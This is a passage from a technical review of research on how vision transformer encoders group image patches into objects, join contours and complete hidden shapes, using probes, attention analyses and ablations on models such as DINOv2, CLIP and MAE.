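$$P_{\text{quad}} = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ reduce each embedding to a short list of numbers, and the probe compares the two lists. The attention score has the same form, so if one layer's embeddings contain the same-object signal in this way, an attention head in the next layer can use it directly to draw information from patches on the same object. Whether two patches share an object doesn't depend on their order, so Li and colleagues make $W_2$ a copy of $W_1$ with the signs of some rows flipped.

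Suppose each embedding has three numbers. The first two describe appearance, and the third is 1 on the left car and −1 on the right car. The left door is (3, 1, 1), the right door is (3, 1, −1) and the left wheel is (0, 2, 1). The two doors have a cosine similarity of 0.82, while the left door and left wheel have only 0.40, so an affinity map would group the two doors. A quadratic probe that multiplies only the third numbers gives 1 for the left door and left wheel and −1 for the two doors, so it classifies both pairs correctly. Adding the third numbers gives 2 for two left-car patches, −2 for two right-car patches and 0 for a mixed pair, so no single threshold on the sum separates same-car pairs from mixed pairs.

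The diagonal probe is a quadratic probe that multiplies each entry of $x$ only by the same entry of $y$, and it has as many weights as the linear probe. It would succeed in the example, where the signal has its own dimension, but it should do worse than the full quadratic probe if the encoder spreads the signal across many dimensions.

The pointwise probes classify each patch separately and then compare the results:

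$$p = \text{softmax}(W_c x + b), \quad q = \text{softmax}(W_c y + b), \quad P_{\text{point}} = \sum_c p(c)\, q(c)$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the final sum is high when both patches probably have the same label. With class labels such as "car" and "house", this probe tests whether recognising classes is enough to tell if two patches belong to the same object. Li and colleagues also trained a version for individual objects. Since different photographs contain different objects, this version has ten output slots instead of a fixed list of labels, and training matches the slots to the objects in each image in whichever way fits best.

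On DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe outperformed the diagonal probe, the linear probe and both pointwise probes from the middle layers onward. It also outperformed cosine similarity and the encoder's own query-key scores, to which Li and colleagues fitted only a threshold. They conclude that the signal is quadratic, spread across many dimensions, and more specific than object class. Beating the linear probe is weak evidence that the signal is quadratic, because a sum over the two patches would fail with almost any encoding. The other comparisons are more informative, although the pointwise probe for individual objects also had a harder training task.

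### Results by model

The training data came from ADE20K's annotated scenes. A 518 × 518-pixel image contains 1,369 patches (37 × 37), each 14 × 14 pixels. Pairing them all would give nearly a million pairs per image, so in every training pass Li and colleagues drew 64 random patches from each image and used the pairs among those.

Most random pairs lie on different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6 percent of the time. A single threshold on the distance between two embeddings raised this to 77.2 percent. The quadratic probe's best results were:

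| Encoder | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) | Accuracy there (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5 |
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 0.39 | 84.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.65 | 82.9 |
| MAE ViT-L | 0.13 | 76.3 |

These figures come from the final version of the paper. In the first version, posted in October 2025, Li and colleagues assigned the last three scores to different models: 84.2 to CLIP, 82.9 to MAE and 76.3 to the supervised encoder. The abstract of that version therefore ranked MAE well above supervised training, although a caption in its appendix described MAE as close to the baseline.

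The explanations changed with the ranking. In the first version, Li and colleagues argued that MAE must learn grouping because filling in a hidden patch between two objects requires working out which object it belongs to, and that ImageNet labels reward class recognition but not grouping. In the final version, they dropped the argument about MAE and suggested instead that class labels do provide useful information about objects. Both explanations are plausible, but neither version's experiments test them. Li and colleagues write that further analysis is needed to explain how the training tasks produce the signal.

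The comparison also favours DINOv2 because it processed each scene whole, while CLIP processed it in pieces. CLIP normally takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so Li and colleagues cut each larger image into crops of that size to obtain matching patches. Attention can't connect two halves of a car that lie in different crops, which may account for some of CLIP's lower score, and perhaps some of MAE's.

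### Two identical red cars

A probe could get a high average score by separating object classes without separating objects of the same class. To test finer distinctions, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat, and plotted the quadratic probe's scores between patches at successive layers of DINOv2-Large.

In the early layers, the probe matched a patch with others that had a similar surface, whichever object they were on. By the middle layers, it matched a patch mainly with the rest of its own object. In the later layers, scores between different cars rose until the probe largely grouped all the red cars together. A simpler image with two identical cars and a boat showed the same change. Scores for pairs with one patch from each car stayed near 0 until about layer 12 of 24, then rose, and many were close to 1 by the last layer.

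Li and colleagues attribute the merging to a loss of position information. Their proof showed that only position can distinguish identical patches at the start. When they trained linear probes to recover each patch's coordinates, the error rose sharply at layer 21. They suggest that the middle layers use position to separate objects and the later layers discard it in favour of class. This explanation fits the timing only loosely, because the cars begin to merge several layers before position becomes hard to recover.

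A photograph of overlapping deer gives further evidence that the probe can separate real objects of one class. At layer 18, the probe distinguished the deer and matched separate visible pieces of the same animal, the same problem posed by the car behind the lamp post. One photograph doesn't show how often this works, though.

Accuracy on ADE20K peaks at layer 18, although the scores between the two identical cars have already started to rise by then. This is possible because ADE20K rarely tests that distinction. In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the sampling and found that only 1.0 percent of the pairs consisted of two instances of one class. An encoder could merge every pair of cars in the dataset and lose about one point of accuracy. On PASCAL VOC photographs with pairs drawn in the same way, checking only whether two patches had the same class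 gave an AUC of 0.948. AUC is the chance that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Splitting an embedding into features and grouping

The three-number example kept appearance and object identity in separate dimensions. Li and colleagues assume something similar about real embeddings, namely that each is a sum:

$$h(x_t) = f(x_t, c) + b(x_t)$$

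The term $f$ contains the features of patch $t$, given all the patches $c$ in the image, and $b$ represents which other patches belong to the same object as $t$. The paper calls $b$ the binding part, but binding here means grouping patches, not binding features.

Identical objects offer a way to isolate $b$. Take a patch on car A and the corresponding patch on its copy, car B. Their features should be almost equal, so subtracting one embedding from the other leaves mainly the difference in $b$:

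$$h(x_{A}) - h(x_{B}) \approx b(x_{A}) - b(x_{B})$$

In the toy example, the left door minus the right door is (0, 0, 2), and the left wheel minus the right wheel is also (0, 0, 2). If a real encoder marks cars this way, every pair of corresponding patches should give about the same difference.

Li and colleagues tested four copies of a red car, aligned so that the patch grid divided each one identically. They subtracted the patch representations of car A from those of cars B, C and D, then reduced the differences to the three directions in which they varied most. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the same-object signal occupies only a few dimensions.

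An encoder that recorded only each patch's coordinates could produce the same clusters, because car B is at a fixed displacement from car A, so the difference would be nearly the same for every pair of corresponding patches. Li and colleagues allow for this by assigning any positional difference to $b$. The experiment shows that the embeddings distinguish the copies, but not that they contain a marker for each object in addition to its location.

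Natural photographs rarely contain exact copies, so for photographs Li and colleagues use the trained probe to define the grouping part as $b(x) = h(x)^\top W$, where $W$ is the probe's combined weight matrix. They acknowledge that a clean split between features and grouping is a simplification.

### Attention and ablation

If the encoder uses the same-object signal, patches with high probe scores at one layer should attend to each other more at the next. Li and colleagues tested this on the image with two cars and a boat. In the middle layers, the correlations between probe scores and attention weights were 0.163 and 0.201 in the two cases they report. Both are statistically significant but small. Squaring them shows that the probe scores account for only about 3 to 4 percent of the variation in attention.

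Attention serves purposes other than grouping, so a weak correlation is not surprising. In later layers, some background patches received a lot of attention despite low probe scores, perhaps because the network reuses them for internal computation, as Darcet and colleagues had found. But attention and probe scores could also correlate because both depend on the patches' nearness or appearance, so the correlation doesn't establish that the signal directs attention.

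The ablations come closer to testing that. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues shuffled the grouping part among half or all of an image's patches. They then retrained linear classifiers for semantic segmentation, which labels each patch by class, and instance segmentation, which also separates individual objects. They scored both by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. They also measured DINO's training loss, which is lower when the outputs for different views of an image match better.

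| Share of patches shuffled | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |

In a second experiment, they used the true object outlines to improve the grouping part. They moved each patch's $b$ towards the average for its object:

$$\tilde{b}_i = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{b}_{\text{object}} + \alpha\, b_i$$

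With $\alpha = 1$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = 0$ every patch on an object has the same grouping part. Setting $\alpha = 0$ raised the instance score from 35.1 to 37.0 but lowered the semantic score slightly, from 44.1 to 43.6. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ improved both scores relative to $\alpha = 1$, to 36.4 and 44.9.

Shuffling $b$ hurt instance segmentation more than semantic segmentation, and full replacement helped only instance segmentation. Both results would be expected if $b$ carries information about individual objects. But shuffling also lowered the score on semantic segmentation by 4.9 points, and that task requires only class labels, so $b$ probably carries class information too. Li and colleagues did not shuffle an unrelated part of equal size as a control, so some of the drop could occur just because shuffling produces unusual embeddings.

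Li and colleagues write in the abstract that removing the signal degrades downstream performance, meaning performance on tasks that use the encoder's output. In the limitations section, they write that the study does not establish a causal relationship between object binding and downstream performance. This more cautious reading fits the evidence better. The probe's directions contain information that helps with segmentation, but it remains unclear whether grouping is the reason, and the study did not test counting or answering questions about images.

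### How the signal changes with distance

Two random patches on one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined this possibility. He trained probes on DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large with equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then looked only at same-object pairs and sorted them by the distance $d$ between the patches. The probability that the probe gave to "same" fell with distance and levelled off:

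$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\, e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

Here $c$ is the probability at long distances, $a$ is the extra probability at zero distance, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the extra probability shrinks with distance. On COCO, another collection of photographs with outlined objects, DINOv3's probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fit gave $\lambda \approx 5.5$ patches and $c \approx 0.43$. The extra probability therefore shrinks by 63 percent every 5.5 patches, so a pair 5.5 patches farther apart than the nearest pairs would have a probability of about 0.53.

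Larger objects contain more distant pairs, so Singal repeated the measurement within narrow ranges of object size on ADE20K. For DINOv3, pairs less than three patches apart scored 0.74 at every size. Pairs 15 to 22 patches apart scored 0.57 on objects covering 8 to 16 patches and 0.52 on objects covering 64 or more. Distance thus explains most of the effect of size in the raw results, where the probe correctly accepted 97.5 percent of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches but only 61.6 percent on the largest.

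The decline appeared with three kinds of probe, though its size varied. In DINOv3, the difference between near pairs (under 4 patches) and far pairs (over 15) ranged from 0.19 with a quadratic probe to 0.44 with a small neural network. Singal concludes that the decline comes from the encoder's representation, not the probe.

However, the three probes learned from the same kind of data. If nearby patches share an object more often in the training pairs, and the embeddings contain position information, any reasonable probe will learn to use nearness. Some of the decline could therefore reflect a correct assumption that nearby patches in photographs are more likely to share an object. Sabri and colleagues found that nearness alone reached an AUC of 0.79 on COCO, even when both patches lay on objects of the same class.

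Singal agrees that a decline by itself is close to what one would expect, because neighbouring patches have similar features, and gives more weight to the level $c$. But $c$ is hard to interpret alone, because the distance curves include only same-object pairs. A probability of 0.43 for distant patches on one object would be meaningful if the probe gave a much lower probability to equally distant patches on different objects.

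### Objects of the same class, parts and occlusion

Singal's comparison of different-object pairs is more relevant to the two red cars. The probe correctly classified two patches as lying on different objects less often when the objects belonged to the same class. The gap was 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3, each measured at the layer where it was largest. It was still 12.6 points after Singal matched the pairs for distance and 13.1 after he matched them for object size. On COCO the gap was 10.5 points, and it was 27.8 among objects covering fewer than 24 patches.

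Cosine similarity with a fitted threshold showed a smaller deficit, 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. Singal infers that the probe uses class information beyond ordinary similarity. The comparison is suggestive, but a classifier that makes more mistakes on objects of different classes has less room to do worse on objects of the same class, so the smaller deficit doesn't mean that cosine similarity is better at telling two cars apart.

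These results do not quite match those from the red-car image. In DINOv2, Singal found the largest deficit about halfway through the network and the smallest, 4.0 points, at the last layer, but Li and colleagues found that identical cars merged most strongly at that layer. Both findings about depth rest on limited evidence, since Singal tested four layers per model and Li and colleagues used a couple of composed images.

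The results for parts were clearer. ADE20K labels which parts belong to which objects, such as the handle of a mug. Singal found that the probe grouped a patch on a part with a patch on the whole object as often as it grouped two patches within the whole, and far more often than it grouped unrelated patches. The training labels count a patch on the handle and a patch on the mug as the same object, so the result doesn't show whether the encoder also represents the handle as a unit.

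Partly hiding an object made almost no difference to grouping once Singal matched objects by size. Grouping was 0.3 points better for partly hidden objects than for fully visible ones in DINOv3, and 1.3 points worse in DINOv2. Before matching, it was 8 to 10 points better for partly hidden objects, which also tend to be larger and more central in ADE20K.

Singal acknowledges that straight-line distance is a poor measure for a curved or elongated object, where the path along the object may be much longer, and that the comparison with CLIP and MAE used one layer and one probe per model. CLIP showed a similar decline, with $\lambda \approx 7.6$ and an overall AUC of 0.85, while MAE's AUC was 0.54, barely above chance. Singal also did not alter position information or attention to find out what causes the decline.

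### Replications with class and distance controlled

Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained the quadratic probe on artificial images, each with two copies of the same coloured blob 5 to 12 pixels apart. Because the blobs were identical, the probe could not use object class to tell whether two patches came from the same blob or different ones. It reached 99.0 percent accuracy with MAE and 98.7 percent with DINOv2, compared with 50.1 percent for always giving the more common answer.

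This confirms that a quadratic probe can separate identical objects, at least in a simple scene. When Tartaglini and Lepori rotated the blob patches or shuffled their positions, the best scores were still 81 to 87 percent, so the probe could do much of the task without an intact shape. They also found attention heads that follow contours.

Sabri and colleagues controlled for both class and the displacement between patches in photographs. For instance, they compared two patches on one zebra with two patches on different zebras in the same image. For each displacement, such as three rows and one column, they chose equal numbers of same-zebra and cross-zebra pairs, so neither class nor displacement indicated whether two patches were on the same zebra.

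They trained no probe. They instead computed similarity between embeddings, queries, keys or values, as well as the attention weights between patches, choosing the best layer and head on 102 photographs and testing on 101 others. Embedding similarity did only a little better than guessing in all eight encoders, with AUCs from 0.55 to 0.63. The best measure based on queries, keys or attention reached between 0.64 and 0.81. The models rank very differently across these tests:

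| Test | DINOv2 | Supervised | CLIP | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs in ADE20K, quadratic probe (accuracy, %) | 90.2 | 84.2 | 82.9 | 76.3 |
| Two identical blobs, quadratic probe (accuracy, %) | 98.7 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 99.0 |
| Same class and displacement, embedding similarity (AUC) | 0.563 | 0.596 | 0.627 | 0.621 |
| Same class and displacement, attention weights (AUC) | 0.795 | 0.648 | 0.779 | 0.812 |

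MAE ranks last on ordinary ADE20K pairs but first in two of the other tests. Adeli and colleagues also found that a probe predicted whether two dots lay on the same object better from MAE's features than from those of supervised encoders. MAE may encode location well and class poorly, since class information helps a lot on ordinary ADE20K pairs but not at all in the blob and zebra tests. The studies also used different model sizes and image preparation, so it is too early to conclude that masked modelling produces weak grouping.

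The low scores for embedding similarity don't contradict Li and colleagues, since a trained probe can pick out dimensions that have little effect on cosine similarity. But neither study trained a quadratic probe on same-class pairs matched for displacement, so we don't know how well the embeddings separate instances in ordinary photographs without class and displacement as cues.

Sabri and colleagues also found where the successful heads get their information. In one head at layer 10 of 12 in DINOv2, patches on the same individual tend to attend to the same region of the image. The average position of a patch's attention, which they call its address, separated individuals with an AUC of 0.87. For pairs of parts that look different, such as a head and a torso, the address distinguished pairs from the same individual from pairs from two individuals with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651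 for embedding similarity.

When they pasted two identical zebras into a photograph, the patches of each copy had a separate address. Moving one copy shifted its address by 4.7 patches on average and the other copy's by about 1. This head is close to the end of the network, where Li and colleagues' probe merges identical cars. The encoder may therefore still separate instances in the attention of some heads, even when a probe on the embeddings merges them.

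Part of the mechanism is spatial. Averaged over many photographs, the keys in this head follow a smooth function of row $r$ and column $c$, so each query favours locations approximately according to

$$F(r,c) = \alpha r + \beta c + \gamma r^2 + \delta c^2 + \epsilon r c$$

The query determines the five coefficients. The linear terms shift attention towards one side of the image, and the others can concentrate it around a particular object. Two patches that look different can attend to the same region if their queries produce similar coefficients.

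Sabri and colleagues tested this by editing queries in 215 photographs of people. They replaced the coefficients of a patch on person A with those of a patch on person B, then measured the attention going to B minus the attention going to A. This difference rose from −0.50 to 0.22, so B now received more attention than A. Random changes of the same size that left the coefficients intact had almost no effect. With this control, which the shuffling experiment lacked, the result is good evidence that the spatial part of the query determines where this head attends. The effect was weaker in two later heads that also separate individuals, where attention shifted towards B but A still received more.

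## How contours are joined and missing parts filled in

When one red car partly hides another, adjacent patches on either side of the border can have the same colour. The front car's outline still separates them, because it runs smoothly across many patches, while the rear car's outline stops where it meets the front car's. An encoder that can follow an edge from patch to patch therefore has a cue that colour and distance don't provide.

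People also join edges across gaps. They can recognise a drawing with most of its lines erased, and in some figures they see an edge where the image contains none. Studies of whether vision networks do the same have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because the studies measure different things.

### Following an edge from patch to patch

An edge that crosses into a neighbouring patch leaves the first patch and enters the second at the same height and angle. Attention could detect this match if the query of one patch encoded where an edge leaves its right side, and the key of the patch to its right encoded where an edge enters its left side. The score $q_i \cdot k_j$ would then be high if the two pieces lined up and lower if the second piece sat four pixels too low. A patch can pass on information from its neighbour at the next layer, so after several layers, distant patches on the same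 outline can share information even if no head compared them directly.

Tartaglini and Lepori looked for evidence of this in seven encoders, each with 12 layers. Their quadratic probe could tell two identical blobs apart even when the gap between them was narrower than a patch. To find out how much the probe's success depended on the blobs' outlines, they trained it on intact blobs and tested it on scrambled ones. In one version, they rotated every patch on a blob by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the other, they shuffled the patches among the positions the blob occupied. Both versions keep the blob's pixels in the same area but break its outline.

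Even on the easier of the two scrambled versions, the probe's best accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower than on intact blobs, depending on the encoder. The drop was larger, 9 to 17 points, for open curves six pixels thick, which have no filled interior. With DINOv2, accuracy on curves fell from 97.3 to 80.7 percent.

The probe still did far better than chance on scrambled blobs, so most of its success didn't require an unbroken outline. Proximity can explain this, since shuffling keeps every patch within its own blob's area and nearby patches still usually belong together. Similarity alone can't, because the two blobs have the same colour, but it may help indirectly by distinguishing both blobs from the strip of background between them. Rotation also changes nothing in the middle of a blob, where the patches are a solid colour.

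The drop in accuracy also doesn't measure continuity alone, because the probe was not trained on scrambled images and some of its errors may come from the images' unfamiliar jagged edges.

### Attention heads that respond to continuous lines

Tartaglini and Lepori then searched for individual heads that respond to continuity. In an image of a single blob, they took one patch from the edge and slid it past the position where its piece of outline lined up with the pieces next to it. At each displacement $t$, they recorded the largest attention weight from a neighbouring edge patch to the moved patch. They then repeated this with the moved patch rotated, which keeps its pixels but breaks the line. The continuity index of a head is the ratio of the two weights, with a minimum of 1:

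$$S(t) = \max\left(1,\ \frac{A_{\text{unrotated}}(t)}{A_{\text{rotated}}(t)}\right)$$

If a head gives the patch a weight of 0.40 when the line continues and 0.05 when it doesn't, the index is 8. A head that attends to patches based only on how near they are gives both versions the same weight, so its index is 1. In the heads with the highest indices, $S(t)$ peaked at $t = 0$, where the line was continuous, and fell as the patch moved out of alignment.

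Most of these heads were in the first four layers. In the supervised encoders, they clustered in layers 1 and 2, while in DINOv2 and MAE they continued through layers 4 and 5. The probe's accuracy tended to rise at about the same depth. Two untrained networks had an index of 1 in every layer except the first, so the later heads must be a product of training. A high index in the first layer is weaker evidence, because the untrained networks also had some heads with a high index there.

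The same heads tended to stand out with other images. Tartaglini and Lepori repeated the measurement on open curves and on photographed objects from ImageNet. Across datasets, the indices of the 144 heads in each model had an average correlation of 0.664. This is good evidence that the heads respond to more than one artificial shape, although over half of the variation remains unexplained.

To test whether the same-object signal depends on these heads, Tartaglini and Lepori ablated the five with the highest indices in the layers before the probe, replacing each head's output with its average. They checked whether accuracy fell more on intact shapes than on scrambled ones. For comparison, they also ablated 20 random sets of heads, taking the same number from each layer. In at least one layer of each model, ablating the continuity heads usually had a more selective effect than ablating the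 random sets.

Tartaglini and Lepori call this result somewhat preliminary. Many models have more than five plausible continuity heads, so the random sets may have included some of them. The main comparison also uses the layer with the most selective effect in each model, which favours a positive result. The heads probably contribute to what the probe reads, but it is not yet known how much they matter in photographs, where colour and texture also separate objects.

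### Recognising objects from fragments

Contour integration is psychologists' term for joining separate fragments into an outline. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested it in 50 people and 1,038 networks. They converted pictures of everyday objects, such as bananas and shovels, into fragments placed along the objects' contours, and varied the number of fragments from 12 to 100 percent of the maximum. The fragments were either short segments that followed the contour or dots, which have no direction. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 12 categories, so guessing would be correct 8.3 percent of the time.

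The researchers tested networks in two ways. For those trained to recognise ImageNet classes, they matched the original outputs to the 12 categories. They also trained a new linear classifier on each network's frozen features, using 120 fragmented images at each level. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of fragments, and the curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to people and existing pretrained networks give these approximate scores:

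| Fragments shown (% of maximum) | People (%) | Networks with a new classifier (%) | Networks with original outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21 | 25 | 7 |
| 35 | 52 | 35 | 11 |
| 100 | 83 | 44 | 15 |

With very few fragments, people did no better than networks with a new classifier, but they gained much more from each added fragment. Most networks, like people, did very well when the contours were complete, so the difficulty was in joining the fragments. Lonnqvist and colleagues write that at 35 percent the networks were barely above chance even with a new classifier. This understates the networks' fitted score, which was about four times chance.

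Individual networks also varied widely around these averages. Across all conditions, the best vision transformer scored 54 percent with a new classifier, compared with an average of 59 percent for people. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, came close to human performance without any extra training, but its score doesn't show how much its visual encoder contributed.

Training set size predicted performance best, with a correlation of 0.814 across all the networks, compared with 0.334 for computation per image. Architecture mattered relatively little. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, transformers averaged 31.2 percent and convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image, averaged 32.5 percent. Transformers had no advantage when the training data was the same, even though attention can link distant fragments in a single layer. The largest datasets come from the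 web and probably contain more drawings and other unusual images than ImageNet, so the number of images may not be the whole explanation.

Both people and networks did better with segments than with dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference the integration bias and found that it was larger in networks trained on more data ($r = 0.594$) and in networks that did better overall. The link with overall performance is partly automatic, because a network that guesses on both versions has no bias. They also trained a small convolutional network on both fragmented and ordinary images. It became better at recognising fragments and relied more on shape relative to texture, but was slightly worse at recognising colour photographs.

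Neuroscientists have traditionally attributed contour integration largely to sideways connections between neurons in the primary visual cortex. These results suggest that a network can learn it without such connections. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes a study in which networks without feedback connections also learned to integrate contours after further training. These networks generalised across a wide range of curvatures only if they were trained on the kinds of contour people recognise most easily.

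### Filling in what is hidden

In the Kanizsa triangle, three black discs each have a wedge missing, and the missing wedges face one another. Most people see a white triangle lying on top of three complete discs, and the triangle's edges seem to continue across the blank paper between the discs. Psychologists call seeing these edges modal completion. Seeing the discs continue behind the triangle is amodal completion, which also happens when a lamp post hides the middle of a car.

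MAE is a natural model to test because its training task is to fill in hidden patches. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) examined how MAE's encoder represents Kanizsa figures. They reduced the activity of selected attention heads to the three directions in which it varied most and displayed these as colours. The area of the illusory triangle stood out from its surroundings when the discs lined up, but not when the researchers turned them out of alignment.

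In a curve made of dots, the activity was similar at the dots and in the gaps between them. Squares close together also had similar activity, which Li, Wen and colleagues interpret as grouping by proximity. That example is less convincing because the embeddings also contain position information, which could make the activity at nearby squares similar without any grouping. The researchers chose which heads to display and describe their evidence as correlational.

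They also measured sensitivity to the overall arrangement of an image. Each trial contained one original image and two versions with similar local texture but a scrambled arrangement, and the network had to pick the odd one out. MAE and CLIP did better than supervised networks, and some models did better than people. Further training on image classification lowered the scores. In one convolutional network pretrained in the MAE style, keeping only the strongest 20 percent of activations after this further training raised the score from 69.8 to 94.6. Classification training may therefore have made information about the arrangement harder to read without removing it. But the test doesn't measure any particular Gestalt cue.

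In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, a follow-up from the same university, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked at the pixels that MAE reconstructs. When they hid the middle of a line, MAE usually drew a line through the gap if the two visible ends were aligned, and a blurred or displaced mark if they were not. A network could do this by extending whatever is next to the gap, so they kept the area next to the gap fixed and changed something farther away.

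In one experiment, researchers hid a dot in a symmetrical pattern and moved its mirror-image dot up or down by as much as 12 pixels. The reconstructed dot moved with the mirror-image dot, and became fainter when they removed the mirror-image dot or disrupted the symmetry of the other dots. In another experiment, they hid one segment of a contour and rotated five distant segments, leaving the two neighbouring ones unchanged. The reconstructed segment often became weaker or more diffuse.

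These results come from illustrated examples rather than averages, but they show that distant elements can change how MAE completes a local gap. They don't establish that MAE prefers closed shapes, because it still filled the hidden gap when Li, Lin and colleagues cut more openings into distant parts of the outline, and the completion did not weaken steadily as openings were added.

### Training on images with scrambled form

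If MAE learns completion from the structure of natural images, training it on images without that structure should weaken completion. Li, Lin and colleagues tested this with texforms, synthetic images that keep some of a photograph's texture, colour and coarse form but scramble the arrangement of its objects. They took two copies of the same trained MAE and continued training one on 100,000 photographs and the other on texforms made from those photographs, each for 500 passes through the data.

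They then hid the spaces between the discs of 20 Kanizsa squares, some with straight sides and others with sides that curved inwards or outwards. They scored the reconstructed edges with boundary F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of reconstructed edge pixels within two pixels of the expected edge, and $R$ is the share of the expected edge within two pixels of a reconstructed edge. Both extra and missing edges therefore lower F1. The average F1 was 0.516 after training on photographs and 0.263 after training on texforms. The reconstructed edges were also much fainter after texform training.

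In a second test, the nearby edges and the overall shape suggested different completions. For example, the researchers hid one arm of a cross. Extending the nearby edges gives a straight side, while restoring the symmetry gives a fourth arm. A circle with a missing lobe posed the same choice. Li, Lin and colleagues compared each reconstruction with both answers across 72 versions of each shape. The table gives the mean squared error, so the lower of the two numbers indicates the completion that MAE favoured:

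| Model | Cross, straight side | Cross, fourth arm | Circle, smooth edge | Circle, extra lobe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MAE | 0.225 | 0.050 | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| Further training on photographs | 0.269 | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Further training on texforms | 0.007 | 0.247 | 0.022 | 0.122 |

The original MAE favoured the symmetrical completion for both shapes, clearly for the cross and only slightly for the circle. Texform training reversed this preference for both. Training on photographs preserved it for the cross but made the two errors nearly equal for the circle. This is good evidence that the training images affect the balance between nearby edges and overall form. However, the study has only one training run of each kind. It also started from a model that could already complete shapes, so it doesn't show how the ability first develops.

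MAE's reconstruction also depends on its decoder, a second network that turns the encoder's output into pixels. Developers discard the decoder when they use the encoder for other tasks. Li, Lin and colleagues therefore swapped encoders and decoders between the two trained copies and scored how each pairing completed a cross, from −1 (straight side) to +1 (fourth arm). The encoder and decoder trained on photographs scored +0.83 together. Replacing that decoder with the one trained on texforms gave −0.59, and replacing the encoder instead gave −0.97. So the symmetrical completion needed both the encoder and the decoder trained on photographs, although mismatched parts may just work badly together.

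Ablating decoder heads gave no sign of a single completion mechanism. When the researchers removed the 32 of 128 heads most important for continuing a contour, the error rose almost to its level for misaligned contours. But the 16 heads most important for continuing a contour included none of the 16 most important for the position of Kanizsa edges. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026) studied BEiT, which also learns by predicting hidden patches, and its related tendency to complete shapes as convex.

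### Why studies disagree about Gestalt grouping

Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They adapted a test in which people look for the odd image among four. At first, each image contains one dot, which is in a different place in the odd image. The experimenter then adds the same second dot to all four images, so the dots are close together in some images and far apart in others. The added dot provides no information by itself, but people find the odd image 0.38 seconds faster, because the distance between the dots is easier to see than the position of one dot.

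For networks, Biscione and Bowers measured the distance $D$ between the activations for two images, before and after adding the shared dot:

$$\text{CE} = \frac{D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}}{D_{\text{after}} + D_{\text{before}}}$$

If adding the dot raises the distance from 4 to 6, this configural effect is 0.2, and the images have become easier to tell apart, as they do for people. A negative value means they have become harder to tell apart.

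Among 16 networks, the supervised convolutional ones had positive effects for proximity and for dots in a line, but only at the output layer. Supervised vision transformers responded consistently to proximity but inconsistently to the other cues. Both DINO models had negative effects. In the middle layers, the effects were negative in almost every network, whereas human grouping begins before recognition. More complex line figures gave less consistent results, and only three networks had positive effects for all five figures that help people most.

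A negative effect doesn't prove that a network fails to represent proximity. Adding the same dot to two images makes them more similar, and any response to the new relation between the dots has to outweigh that added similarity. The effects also depend on the measure used to compare activations. Biscione and Bowers mainly used Euclidean distance, which depends on the lengths of the activation vectors. With cosine similarity, which ignores length, the effects became much weaker and some positive ones turned negative.

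Studies of closure show the same sensitivity to method. In *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), researchers trained networks to classify complete polygons and tested them on incomplete ones. They found no closure. Many of the same researchers then tried other methods on nine convolutional networks. Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Closure*, first checked whether aligned fragments of a triangle produced activations more like those of a complete triangle than disordered fragments did. They also measured the configural effect with parts of squares, and used line fragments and Kanizsa figures for both tests:

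| Test | Line fragments | Kanizsa figures |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a complete triangle | 7 of 9 networks | 6 of 9, all weakly |
| Configural effect with squares | 8 of 9 networks | 5 of 9 |

ResNet-50 failed both similarity tests and passed both configural tests, while SqueezeNet did the reverse. Only VGG16 and DenseNet-121 passed all four. When the gaps were large and little of each side was visible, most networks had negative configural effects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks may be better at amodal than modal completion. They also note that the discs in Kanizsa figures take up more space, and that some overlap between the images may have diluted the similarity results.

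These closure tests used only convolutional networks, so they provide little direct evidence about the encoders in vision-language models. The dispute also depends on which part of a network researchers examine. Biscione and Bowers compared the activity of whole layers for two separate images. Tartaglini and Lepori examined relations between patches within one image and searched 144 heads for the most responsive. Tartaglini and Lepori found continuity heads in DINO, and a probe separated the identical blobs with 91.2 percent accuracy, even though DINO's output had failed Biscione and Bowers's tests. An encoder can represent which patches form a continuous line even if its whole-image vector does not change as human reaction times would predict.

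## Which region is the figure and which the background

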